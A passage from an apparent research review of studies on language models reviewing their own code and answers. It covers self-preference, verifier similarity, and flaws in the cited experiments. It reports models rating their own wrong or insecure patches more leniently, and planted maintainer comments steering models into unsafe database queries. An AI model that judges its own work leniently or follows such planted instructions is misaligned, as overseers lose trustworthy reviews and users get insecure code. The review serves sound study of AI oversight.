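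This agrees with Crupi and colleagues' conclusion that only GPT-4 showed any self-bias and that its bias was very small. Their significance test is weaker evidence than the table because it compares a judge's raw verdicts on its own functions with its verdicts on other functions, without accounting for how many were correct. It therefore can't separate bias from legitimate self-preference. The null result in the table also matches what Gu and colleagues found for incorrect programs written by the reviewers in their study.

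The bias coefficient has a drawback that matters when writers differ in skill. Write *p* for the share of a writer's programs that are correct. Then

bias coefficient = (1 − p) × false acceptance rate − p × false alarm rate

On Java, GPT-4 accepted 50% of wrong functions and rejected 28% of correct ones. A judge with these error rates for every writer would overrate a writer by 34 points if 20% of the writer's programs were correct, but by only 3 points if 60% were. Subtracting each writer's average removes most of this effect but not all, because the effect is larger for judges that make more errors.

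The same arithmetic affects the study's most prominent finding, that models undervalue code written by people. The five judges' average coefficient was −0.45 for human functions and positive for every model's functions. Crupi and colleagues had kept only human functions that passed their tests, so *p* was 100% and the coefficient couldn't be positive, because the only possible error was to reject a correct function.

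The finding may still have some basis. GPT-4 rejected 47% of the human functions but 28% of all correct Java functions. The 28% includes the human functions, so GPT-4 must have rejected correct model-written functions less often than that. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. The gap may also come from a difference in tasks. The human functions cover every task in the set, while the models' correct functions cover only the tasks that models could solve, which may also be easier to judge. Comparing correct human and model-written functions for the same tasks would separate these explanations.

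All of this concerns code, but the judges were models from 2023 and 2024 that gave only a verdict. The published table covers Java, and Crupi and colleagues say the Python results agree with it.

### Crossed judges outside code

A crossed design can detect large preferences for a model's own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked the answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured their own answers, including two Qwen models whose answers nearly always ranked near the bottom.

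Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer controls for its general quality, and ranking prevents a judge from rating every answer generously. The remaining effect is an interaction between writer and judge, and it is much clearer than in either study of code. Judges' taste could still explain it, as it could in Yang and colleagues' study, because no hidden test can determine which ranking of a medical answer is right.

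When the question is narrower, the preference can disappear. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems reviewed scientific papers containing errors that researchers had planted. Three judge models from different companies then decided whether each review had detected the planted error. On about 2,000 cases each in astrophysics and machine learning, the judges did not favor systems built on their own model families enough to inflate the results. Whether a review mentions a particular error is mostly a matter of fact, which leaves little room for a judge's preferences. Deciding whether code is correct, as checked by hidden tests, is closer to this task than to ranking medical advice.

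### Solvers and verifiers that resemble each other

The largest crossed experiment here did not include code. Lu and colleagues tested models as solvers, which answer a question, and as verifiers, which judge an answer. Their nine sets of questions covered mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. They sorted the solver-verifier pairs into self-verification, verification within a family (such as a large Llama 3 model checking a small one) and verification across families.

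Their main measure, verifier gain, estimates how much a verifier would help if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. If the solver is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *T* of right answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, then

verifier gain = p × T / (p × T + (1 − p) × F) − p

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. With *p* at 60%, *T* at 90% and *F* at 30%, it is 82%, a gain of 22 points. Doubling *F* to 60% cuts the gain to 9 points. Lu and colleagues checked the formula by resampling answers with 144 pairs of models. The predicted gains matched the measured gains more closely as they allowed more attempts.

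Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers, larger when it verified answers from another model in the same family, and largest when the two models came from different families. For the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-verification produced almost no gain. Lu and colleagues conclude that strong models become worse at verifying their own answers and better at verifying those of other models, and they advise against using a strong reasoning model to check its own work.

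Part of this trend follows from the formula. A solver that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Suppose a verifier always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. It adds 6 points for a solver that is right 90% of the time and 25 points for one that is right half the time. A strong model checking its own answers is like the first case, and the same model checking other models' answers is usually closer to the second. It would therefore seem worse at verifying its own answers even if it treated all answers alike.

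This arithmetic doesn't explain all the results. The comparison between self-verification and cross-family verification is fairer when averaged over all the models, because every model serves as both writer and verifier. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why more accurate models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers, though the subtlety of those answers may. After training for reasoning, Qwen models likewise accepted more of their own wrong answers, while becoming more useful verifiers for other families. But the training had also changed their answers, so the verifiers were no longer judging the same mistakes.

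Lu and colleagues then asked whether similarity between the solver and verifier matters even when they are different models. They converted each written solution into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar texts similar numbers, and measured how close two models' solutions to the same problem were. They compared 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike. Among pairs from different families, verifier gain fell significantly as similarity rose.

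A second measure of similarity partly addresses the concern that strong models both resemble one another and make mistakes that are hard to catch. Lu and colleagues recorded the probability each verifier assigned to each solver's text, then subtracted the solver's average over all verifiers, because some models' text is easy for every verifier to predict. Verifiers that assigned the text a higher probability still accepted more wrong answers. The solver's strength can't easily explain this result, because the measure compares different verifiers on the same solver's answers. Within families, however, verifier gain rose slightly with similarity on this measure instead of falling.

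*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* supports the same link, but it measures similarity by the mistakes two models make rather than by how their solutions read. Judges systematically favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own.

Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a bias towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own. But models that write similar solutions probably make more of the same mistakes, so shared blind spots would explain the result just as well as favouritism.

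We don't know how strong the link is for code. In their tasks, verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Code review may involve both, since a reviewer needs logic to follow a loop and factual recall to know what a library function returns. Their advice to choose a verifier whose reasoning differs from the solver's also needs qualifying, because Codex differed from Claude and still made Claude's programs worse.

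### How different are the strongest reviewers?

If resemblance matters, a second model will add less than its different name suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten judges and *r* at 0.21, this gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent judges, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Two judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

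*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether agentic coding work, in which models work through a programming task in many steps, met a list of requirements. The judges' errors overlapped by 20.6% on average. The paper calls this surprisingly low, but it may be consistent with Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.21. If two judges are each wrong in a fifth of cases and their errors have that correlation, both are wrong in about 23% of the cases that at least one gets wrong. If the paper measures overlap in this way, its figure is close to that and about twice what independent errors would give.

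The three models also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, so it would reject work that another judge passed, whichever model had done the work. Such differences belong to the reviewer effect. An experiment with a single writer can't separate them from the effect of being a different model, and this applies to much of the research on adding a second reviewer, including the planted-error experiment by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

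## Adding a fresh session or a second model as reviewer

A team can make a review more independent of the writer by using a fresh session or a different model. An experimenter can test whether this helps by changing only the reviewer. Song did this in two papers, using the same work and the same planted bugs (defects inserted on purpose) in both.

### The same model in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten short pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Five errors were then planted in each piece, 150 in total. Claude reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, which differed in what it could see.

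Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For example, a reviewer with 100% recall and 50% precision has an F1 of 67%.

| What Claude could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session: the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session: the whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
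| Fresh session: the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second pass: the conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The paper's first version claimed that review in a fresh session beat review in the same session (p = 0.008) and that this ranking held in all three runs. But the test used only the first run, in which F1 was 37.2% for fresh-session review and 25.7% for same-session review. The ranking reversed in the second run, with 25.0% for fresh-session review and 28.6% for same-session review.

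Song later found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so they may not be what Claude wrote. Song excluded the run, and the remaining difference of 28.6% against 27.1% isn't statistically significant (p = 0.26). The excluded run had scored 19.4%, and keeping it would have made the difference significant (p = 0.043).

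The corrected results also don't suggest that Claude reviewed its work leniently in the original conversation. It reported more problems there than in a fresh session (5.6 per piece against 4.5) and found the same number of planted errors, about 1.4. The fresh session's small advantage in F1 came from reporting fewer problems that weren't on the list.

The fresh session beat a second pass in the original conversation (p = 0.004). However, Claude wrote many of its fresh-session reviews in English and most of its same-session reviews in Korean, the language of the material, so the two sets of reviews differed in language as well as session.

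Letting the reviewer and writer talk also lowered F1 in another experiment by Song, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026). F1 fell from 37.6% with a single fresh-session review to 30.3% with one in which the reviewer asked questions, received answers and reviewed again. The extra round found more errors but produced 62% more false positives, which Song attributes partly to reviewers inventing problems once they had run out of real ones. Qiu and Gill had better results from repeated exchanges, but they measured whether the revised program passed its tests, so a false finding affected the result only if it led to a bad revision.

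### Another model as the reviewer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each review the same 30 pieces with and without the original request. The next table compares Claude in a fresh session with the two stronger outside models.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1, all work | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
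| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 23.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall F1, but its lead over Claude wasn't significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude reviewing in its original conversation. So an outside model isn't necessarily a better reviewer.

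On code, Claude's F1 was higher than any outside model's. With the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted bugs in code than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). On the tutorials, all the outside models did better than Claude. Song suggests that Claude's knowledge of its own programming patterns may help it review its code. But there were only ten pieces of code, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

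### Two reviews are better than one

Song also compared how many errors different pairs of reviews found. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). A review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), significantly more (p = 0.006). None of these reviewers saw the original request.

This result may reflect GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors rather than a benefit of using a second model. Its review alone found 64, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, using the 29 pieces for which no GPT-5.4 review had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184).

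The size of the gain also depended on which runs Song paired. The three fresh-session Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best one. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the best mixed pair raised its total only to 58.0%.

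Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the overlap was 35/85, or 41.2%. Two fresh-session Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average. This suggests the two models find somewhat different errors, but the 41.2% comes from a single pair of runs. When Song averaged over all runs of Claude and of GPT-5.4 with the request, the overlap was 46.1%, which is closer to Claude's overlap with itself.

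Low overlap can also result from a difference in skill. If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds only 10 of those 20, the overlap is 50%, but the weaker reviewer adds nothing. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. At their individual success rates, they would together have found about 96 errors if their detections had been independent, but they found 85.

Even a clear advantage for the mixed pair wouldn't show that Claude is a poor judge of its own work. Two reviewers that catch different problems will find more together than two that catch the same ones, even if a person wrote the code. Claude wrote every piece in the experiment, so there is no way to calculate a same-model interaction. That would require a two-by-two table of author and reviewer, with GPT-5.4 writing half the work.

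Song also tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, an existing collection of errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B made in their own answers. When a review by Claude 3 Opus replaced one of two same-model reviews, the share of errors found changed by only half a percentage point, well within chance. The share rose for GPT-4's answers and fell for Llama's. False alarms rose and fell with it, so Claude may mostly have had a different threshold for reporting an error.

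### Problems with the records and the scoring

Song is the sole author of these papers and notes that the earlier ones haven't been peer reviewed. The records of Claude's reviews are incomplete because Claude Code copied the findings into files without keeping the original output. As a result, nobody can check the remaining runs for the problem that led Song to exclude one, and Song describes those runs as unverified. The GPT-5.4 reviewer could read files in its working folder, but Song doesn't know which folder that was, so the reviewer may have had access to the answer files. None of its findings mention them.

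A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error. It awarded points for naming the right line, sharing keywords with the error's description, and giving the right type of error. Naming the exact line was enough on its own, so a complaint about a variable name would count as finding a planted error on the same line. No one checked the matches by hand.

The keywords were mostly in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. This could have exaggerated the advantage of adding GPT-5.4, whose reviews were mostly in Korean.

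### Planted bugs and a model's own mistakes

The planted bugs are a deeper problem. The appendix to *When Does a Second Model Help?* states that Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the original work, also planted the errors, in dedicated sessions. In a function that counts business days, for example, it changed the weekend check so that Saturdays counted as working days.

Claude knew the correct test, including how to handle Saturdays, and broke it deliberately. Bugs planted this way can't reveal a blind spot that affects both Claude's writing and its reviewing. They may even favour Claude as a reviewer, because it was able to think of all of them. This is another possible reason for its high score on code.

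Any mistakes Claude made in the original code would have been more informative than the planted bugs, but Song's list contains only the planted ones. If a reviewer had found one of Claude's own mistakes, it would have counted as a false positive.

Planted bugs can also be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two in 42 hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each design had one version with a natural bug written by a language model and another with a bug planted by changing a single operation in the correct code. Twelve reviewers judged every version without running it. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Reviewers rejected the same correct versions about equally often in both comparisons, so a change in how readily they rejected code doesn't explain the difference.

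The natural bugs were harder to find even though no reviewer had written them. They came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, and none of the reviewers was a Qwen model. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easy to notice, while a model's own mistake is part of code that it wrote to look right.

Mahmud also tested whether repeated reviews by one model help. When three of the models judged the same programs five times, each gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of programs, so a majority vote changed little. Song's Claude reviews varied much more, but they were open-ended lists of problems, which can differ in many more ways than verdicts can.

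*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 84.7% on planted bugs and 6.6% on bugs from real projects. But the real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines against 5, and a program derived the list of real bugs from the lines programmers changed to fix them. If the reviewers were shown those fixes, as the description suggests, the new code no longer contained the bugs. Combining two models' findings reportedly lowered recall, which shouldn't be possible when every finding is kept.

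People can plant bugs that are harder to find than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that a reviewing model missed each one at least once in three attempts. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the natural bugs in the study. However, someone had already spotted all of those natural bugs, so the hardest ones to find were excluded.

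Planted errors can test whether a model treats the same error differently when it appears to be its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses them this way because a model that corrects an error in a user's message but not in its own answer must have the knowledge to correct it. Natural errors don't support this conclusion as easily. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors in mathematics and factual answers as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have missed the others because they lacked the knowledge or because they had a blind spot, and hiding the author doesn't help with either problem.

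### Finding an error and getting it fixed

Recall is also a weak measure of whether a review improves the final result. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once after receiving the reviewer's criticism.

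The reviewer was either the same Gemini model or gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Both reviewed exactly the same solutions.

| | Reviewed by Gemini | Reviewed by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) |
| Rejections that left the answer unchanged | 24 of 59 (41%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 9 | 12 |
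| Correct answers made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Final correct answers (of 100) | 58 | 64 |

Gemini found more errors in its own answers than gpt-oss-20b found in them, but only gpt-oss-20b's reviews significantly improved the final score (p = 0.0005). The final score was 58 with Gemini as reviewer and 64 with gpt-oss-20b, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.238). gpt-oss-20b's reviews led to only three more corrections and three fewer spoiled answers.

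Gemini rejected 18 of its own correct answers, more than a third, so it was hardly lenient towards its own work. The rejections did little damage because Gemini changed only 3 of those answers, making all 3 wrong. If it had made the other 15 wrong too, the final score would have been 43, lower than with no review.

In many of the 41% of rejections that changed nothing, changing nothing was therefore the right choice. Among wrong answers that were rejected, Gemini left 9 of 41 unchanged (22%) after its own reviews and 3 of 27 (11%) after gpt-oss-20b's. The gap remains but is much smaller.

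As in Song's experiments, the outside model may have been the better reviewer. Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b could solve, and Gemini wrote all the solutions. A third reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems and changed no final answers, so being from a different family wasn't enough. Reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unusable and counted as acceptances.

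How the criticism reaches the writer can matter even when every role uses the same model. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 mathematics problems. In one, a separate reviewer sent its criticism to the copy solving the problem. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The separate reviewer's warnings were right more often than the group's (86.1% against 64.4%), but useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, against 93.5% in the group. The group also solved more problems, 89.2% against 85.2%. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism made the results worse, while putting the criticism directly into its working context helped somewhat.

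A model can change its answer without correcting it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined 14 combinations of model, method and question set in mathematics and science. When a model changed an answer after a debate or a review of its own work, the new answer was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. Most of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so they wasted effort but did little harm to the score.

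None of these three studies involved code. In the code experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer wrote the final program itself, so the writer couldn't reject its corrections, good or bad.

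## The same code with a different apparent author or style

Replacing one reviewer with another also changes the reviewer's skill, how readily it flags problems, and the gaps in its knowledge. A cleaner test keeps the reviewer and the code the same and changes only the signs of who wrote the code.

Suppose a model reviews the faulty `longest_run` in two conversations. In one, a user pastes the function without saying where it came from. In the other, the function appears as the model's own earlier work. The loop and the model's ability to follow it are the same both times. If the model has a blind spot about the end of the list, it will miss the bug in both conversations. Apart from chance, the verdicts can differ only if the model responds to the change in presentation.

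Over many programs, the measure is a simple difference:

effect of the cue = share of programs accepted with the cue − share accepted without it

If a model accepts 40 of 100 buggy programs in the neutral form and 52 of the same 100 when they seem to be its own, the cue has added 12 false acceptances. A model's bugs cluster in its hardest tasks, but this can't contribute to the difference because both figures cover the same programs. Correct programs need the same test, since the cue may make the reviewer accept more programs whether or not they have bugs.

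The weakness of this design is that changing the apparent author usually changes something else too. A conversation adds other text, a model's name brings its reputation, and a program in the reviewer's own style may also be easier to read.

### Patches in the model's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* tests whether a model judges a patch differently when the conversation implies that the model wrote it. Models wrote patches for issues in SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, and the benchmark's tests determined which patches were correct. The models then rated patches for correctness on a ten-point scale in three formats:

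- Neutral: a user presents the patch in a new conversation as a proposed fix, without naming its author.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- Previous turn: the patch stands in the conversation as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The study scores the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous turn. At 0.99, it would misrank about 1 in 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong patch, and at 0.89, about 11 in 100.

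GPT-5 recognized most of the wrong patches as wrong in the neutral format, so neither a lack of skill nor a blind spot can explain why it did worse when the same patches appeared in its own turn.

A lower threshold alone can't explain it either, because the ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct ones. If GPT-5 had added a point to every rating, the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)) falls from about 3.3 in the neutral format to about 1.7 in the same turn and 2.0 in the previous turn. Some of this fall may be due to the scale's upper limit, since a correct patch already rated 9 can gain only one point.

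Reviewers also do much worse than an AUROC of 0.99 on harder material. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, where all the wrong patches had passed the benchmark's own tests, Claude 5.5 reviewers accepted at least 45% of them at every setting. The wrong patches here had failed the benchmark's tests. Apparent authorship could have a larger or smaller effect on subtler mistakes than it did here.

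The previous-turn result is easier to interpret than the same-turn result because the study describes the same-turn format inconsistently. In one place it describes the model writing and rating a patch in the same reply, and in another it describes using patches from runs in which the model wasn't asked for a rating.

### Insecure patches

In a second experiment, on security, the researchers added comments to the repository that looked like notes from its maintainers but contained unsafe instructions, such as to build a database query in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the model to rate the risk and say whether the pull request should go ahead.

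Models rated these patches as less risky when the patches appeared to be their own. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve patches that appeared to be their own. It is hard to tell from the ratio alone how many insecure patches would get through, because a fivefold increase could be a rise from 2% to 10%.

Every patch in this experiment was insecure, so the approvals can't show whether the models also became more willing to approve safe patches. In the same-turn format, the model sees the fake maintainer's request when it gives its verdict. That request may also have led to approvals by making the unsafe code look authorised, whoever wrote it. The correctness test is better evidence on both counts because it included good and bad patches and no planted requests.

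Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk didn't consistently reduce the bias. Reasoning had helped Chen and colleagues' judges largely by making them better at judging. The models in this study already judged the patches well in the neutral format, so extra reasoning could help less.

### Why a test on other models' patches can miss the effect

A company that plans to have a model review patches that the model itself wrote might first test it on a fixed set of patches with known labels. Other models or people would typically have written these patches, and the company would insert each one into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it.

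That test could make the arrangement look safe, because Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in Claude's own turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* also repeated the comparison with many pairs of writer and reviewer, measuring how much higher each reviewer rated code in the previous turn than in the neutral format. The increases were largest when the writer and reviewer were the same model.

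This amounts to a same-model interaction, but it is more informative than the interaction in a table of recall because each reviewer serves as its own baseline on the same patches. Difficulty that affects only one model therefore cancels out as well. The remaining effect seems to appear only when the patch is in the model's own turn and the model wrote it.

Suppose a company tests a model on other models' patches and finds that rejecting everything the model rates below 7 catches nearly all the wrong ones. When the model reviews its own patches, it may give many wrong ones an 8, and these will pass the same threshold.

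Song found no leniency in Claude's original conversation, which is compatible with this because the planted errors came from other sessions. The test may have missed leniency towards Claude's real mistakes, as a fixed set of patches would.

It isn't clear why the effect depends on the model having written the patch. The model may respond to a familiar style, or it may scrutinize a patch less when it would have written the same thing anyway, because the patch fits more naturally into its own turn. The conversations were short, with one patch and one rating, while a working coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it reviews anything.

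### Telling the reviewer who wrote the code

Naming an author in a note had much less effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* presented the same insecure patches in the neutral format with a note that the reviewer had written them, a note that another model had, or no note. Each model's average ratings across the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found something similar in *Bias in the Loop*, where judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem. A note in the prompt described where each program had come from. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the first program on 2,103 code-writing pairs.

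| Note about the first program | Chosen when it was right | Chosen when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| From the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 26.1% |
| From a well-known model, AlphaCode2 | 70.0% | 24.3% |
| A revision, edited for correctness | 76.7% | 34.5% |

The judge's choices shifted by less than 2 points when a program was labeled as the work of the judge's own model family, but by 9 or 10 points when it was labeled as a corrected revision of the other program, whether or not it was correct.

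There was some reason for the judge to respond to the second note, since revisions are usually better than first drafts. There was less reason to expect a program to be correct because it came from the judge's own model family. Qwen3-4B may also be an unreliable subject, since Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen judge returned a usable verdict for only about 44% of its inputs. The notes also don't show how a judge responds to a name as such. Testing this would require another condition with a meaningless name, because any label could make a reviewer more or less willing to accept code.

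### Claims in the comments

Comments inside the code can affect a verdict more than the author's identity does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem. The researchers removed the original comments, then made six kinds of change that did not alter the program's behaviour. Six models judged every version, reasoning before each verdict.

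These are GPT-4o's error rates on the Python programs.

| Change to the program | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Comment says "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Comment implies an expert author | 39.2% | 15.4% |
| Comment implies a beginner | 29.0% | 20.4% |
| Random letters as variable names | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| Unused function added | 32.8% | 22.3% |
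| Comments misdescribe the task | 17.5% | 39.5% |

The bare claim of correctness had the largest effect of the changes that made judges more lenient. It changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by an average of 24.7 points, raising it on correct programs and lowering it on wrong ones. A comment implying an expert author had little effect on most judges, and one implying a beginner changed accuracy by 5.6 points on average.

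Misleading descriptions of the task had a large effect in the other direction, averaging 15.3 points. But a false comment is a defect, and a human reviewer might well object to it. The judges were wrong only in that the program still did what the problem asked.

GPT-4o's sensitivity, calculated from the table with the earlier formulas, is between about 1.2 and 1.4 in every row, so the comments mostly shifted its threshold. But GPT-5 became worse at telling its own correct patches from its wrong ones when they appeared in its own turn. Putting a patch in the model's turn probably has an effect that a flattering comment does not, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of code.

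The effect of the "correct code" comment is still relevant to self-review, because a model that has just written a program often ends its reply with a claim that the program works. If the model then reviews the program in the same conversation, that claim is already in its context. The claim could make the model look partial to its own work, even if the same claim from any other author would sway it equally. In the previous-turn format of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the inserted reply consisted of the patch itself, so a claim of success is unlikely to fully explain the result there.

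Asking the judge to think of test cases before giving its verdict helped only a little. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, the comment then raised false acceptances by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from about 72% to 67%.

### Corrections to a model's own draft

A model that judges its own work leniently might also resist having it corrected. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* tested for this resistance in written answers to requests with checkable rules, such as writing everything in capitals or avoiding commas. A program confirmed that a draft broke a rule and that one small edit fixed the violation without breaking another.

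The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit. The experiment covered 85 drafts by four models, with each decision repeated three times.

| Writer of the draft | Drafts | Writer rejected the fix | Fresh model rejected the fix |
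|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Writers rejected valid fixes slightly less often than fresh models did. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Taken at face value, this interval is compatible with at most a small reluctance among writers to accept corrections.

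But the fresh reviewer was always a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness between models. Each writer model rejected about 15% of the fixes, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. If the fresh reviewers of Llama's drafts were stricter than Llama, that could hide some reluctance on Llama's part to accept fixes. Comparing each writer with a fresh session of the same model, as *Self-Attribution Bias* did, would have removed this problem. By its own account, the study also can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

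Besides their difference in method, the two studies could disagree because a proposed fix shows the reviewer where the fault is. A reviewer rating a patch has to find the fault itself, and may miss it if it looks even slightly less carefully. Even a biased reviewer may find it hard to deny that a draft is missing its capitals after seeing them in a proposed fix.

A user who proposes an edit, unlike one who asks for a rating, implies that the draft needs changing. Because models often defer to users, this could cancel any reluctance to change the draft.

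Of the 39 reasons writers gave for rejecting a valid fix, 38 criticised the edit, for example for spoiling a limerick's rhyme, and only one expressed a preference for the original. Some of these objections were probably fair, since the program checked the rules but not rhyme. However, the stated reasons are poor evidence against partiality, because a model that favoured its own draft would probably criticise the edit too.

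An early pilot used labels instead of real conversations. Models accepted 44.3% of the fixes when told they had written the draft and 43.5% when told another AI had. This agrees with the code studies in which a stated author made little difference, although the pilot covered only 11 drafts.

### Can models recognise their own code?

A model might recognize its own code by its style even when the author's name is hidden. *Style, Not Self* tested this with five models: DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models wrote programs for three collections of Python tasks, one of which had 257 tasks from MBPP.

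In the simplest test, a model saw one program and said whether it had written it. One third of the programs were its own, so a model that always said no would be right two thirds of the time. The study therefore uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own programs that it claims + share of others' programs that it disclaims)

Random guessing scores 50%, as does always giving the same answer, and all the results fell between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 never labelled a program as its own in 1,668 attempts, while Grok labelled 97% of its own HumanEval programs and 89% of the other models' as its own. Ordinary accuracy would have made GPT-5 look far better than Grok at recognising its own programs, although the two differed mainly in how readily they labelled any program as their own.

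Models did better at picking their own program from a pair, but only against some opponents. Claude Haiku picked correctly 84% of the time against DeepSeek and 32% against GPT-5. DeepSeek, whose programs were usually shorter, was right about 30% of the time against each of its three opponents. Across the 14 pairings, accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often the model's own program was the longer one. Most of the models seem to have assumed that the longer, better documented program was theirs.

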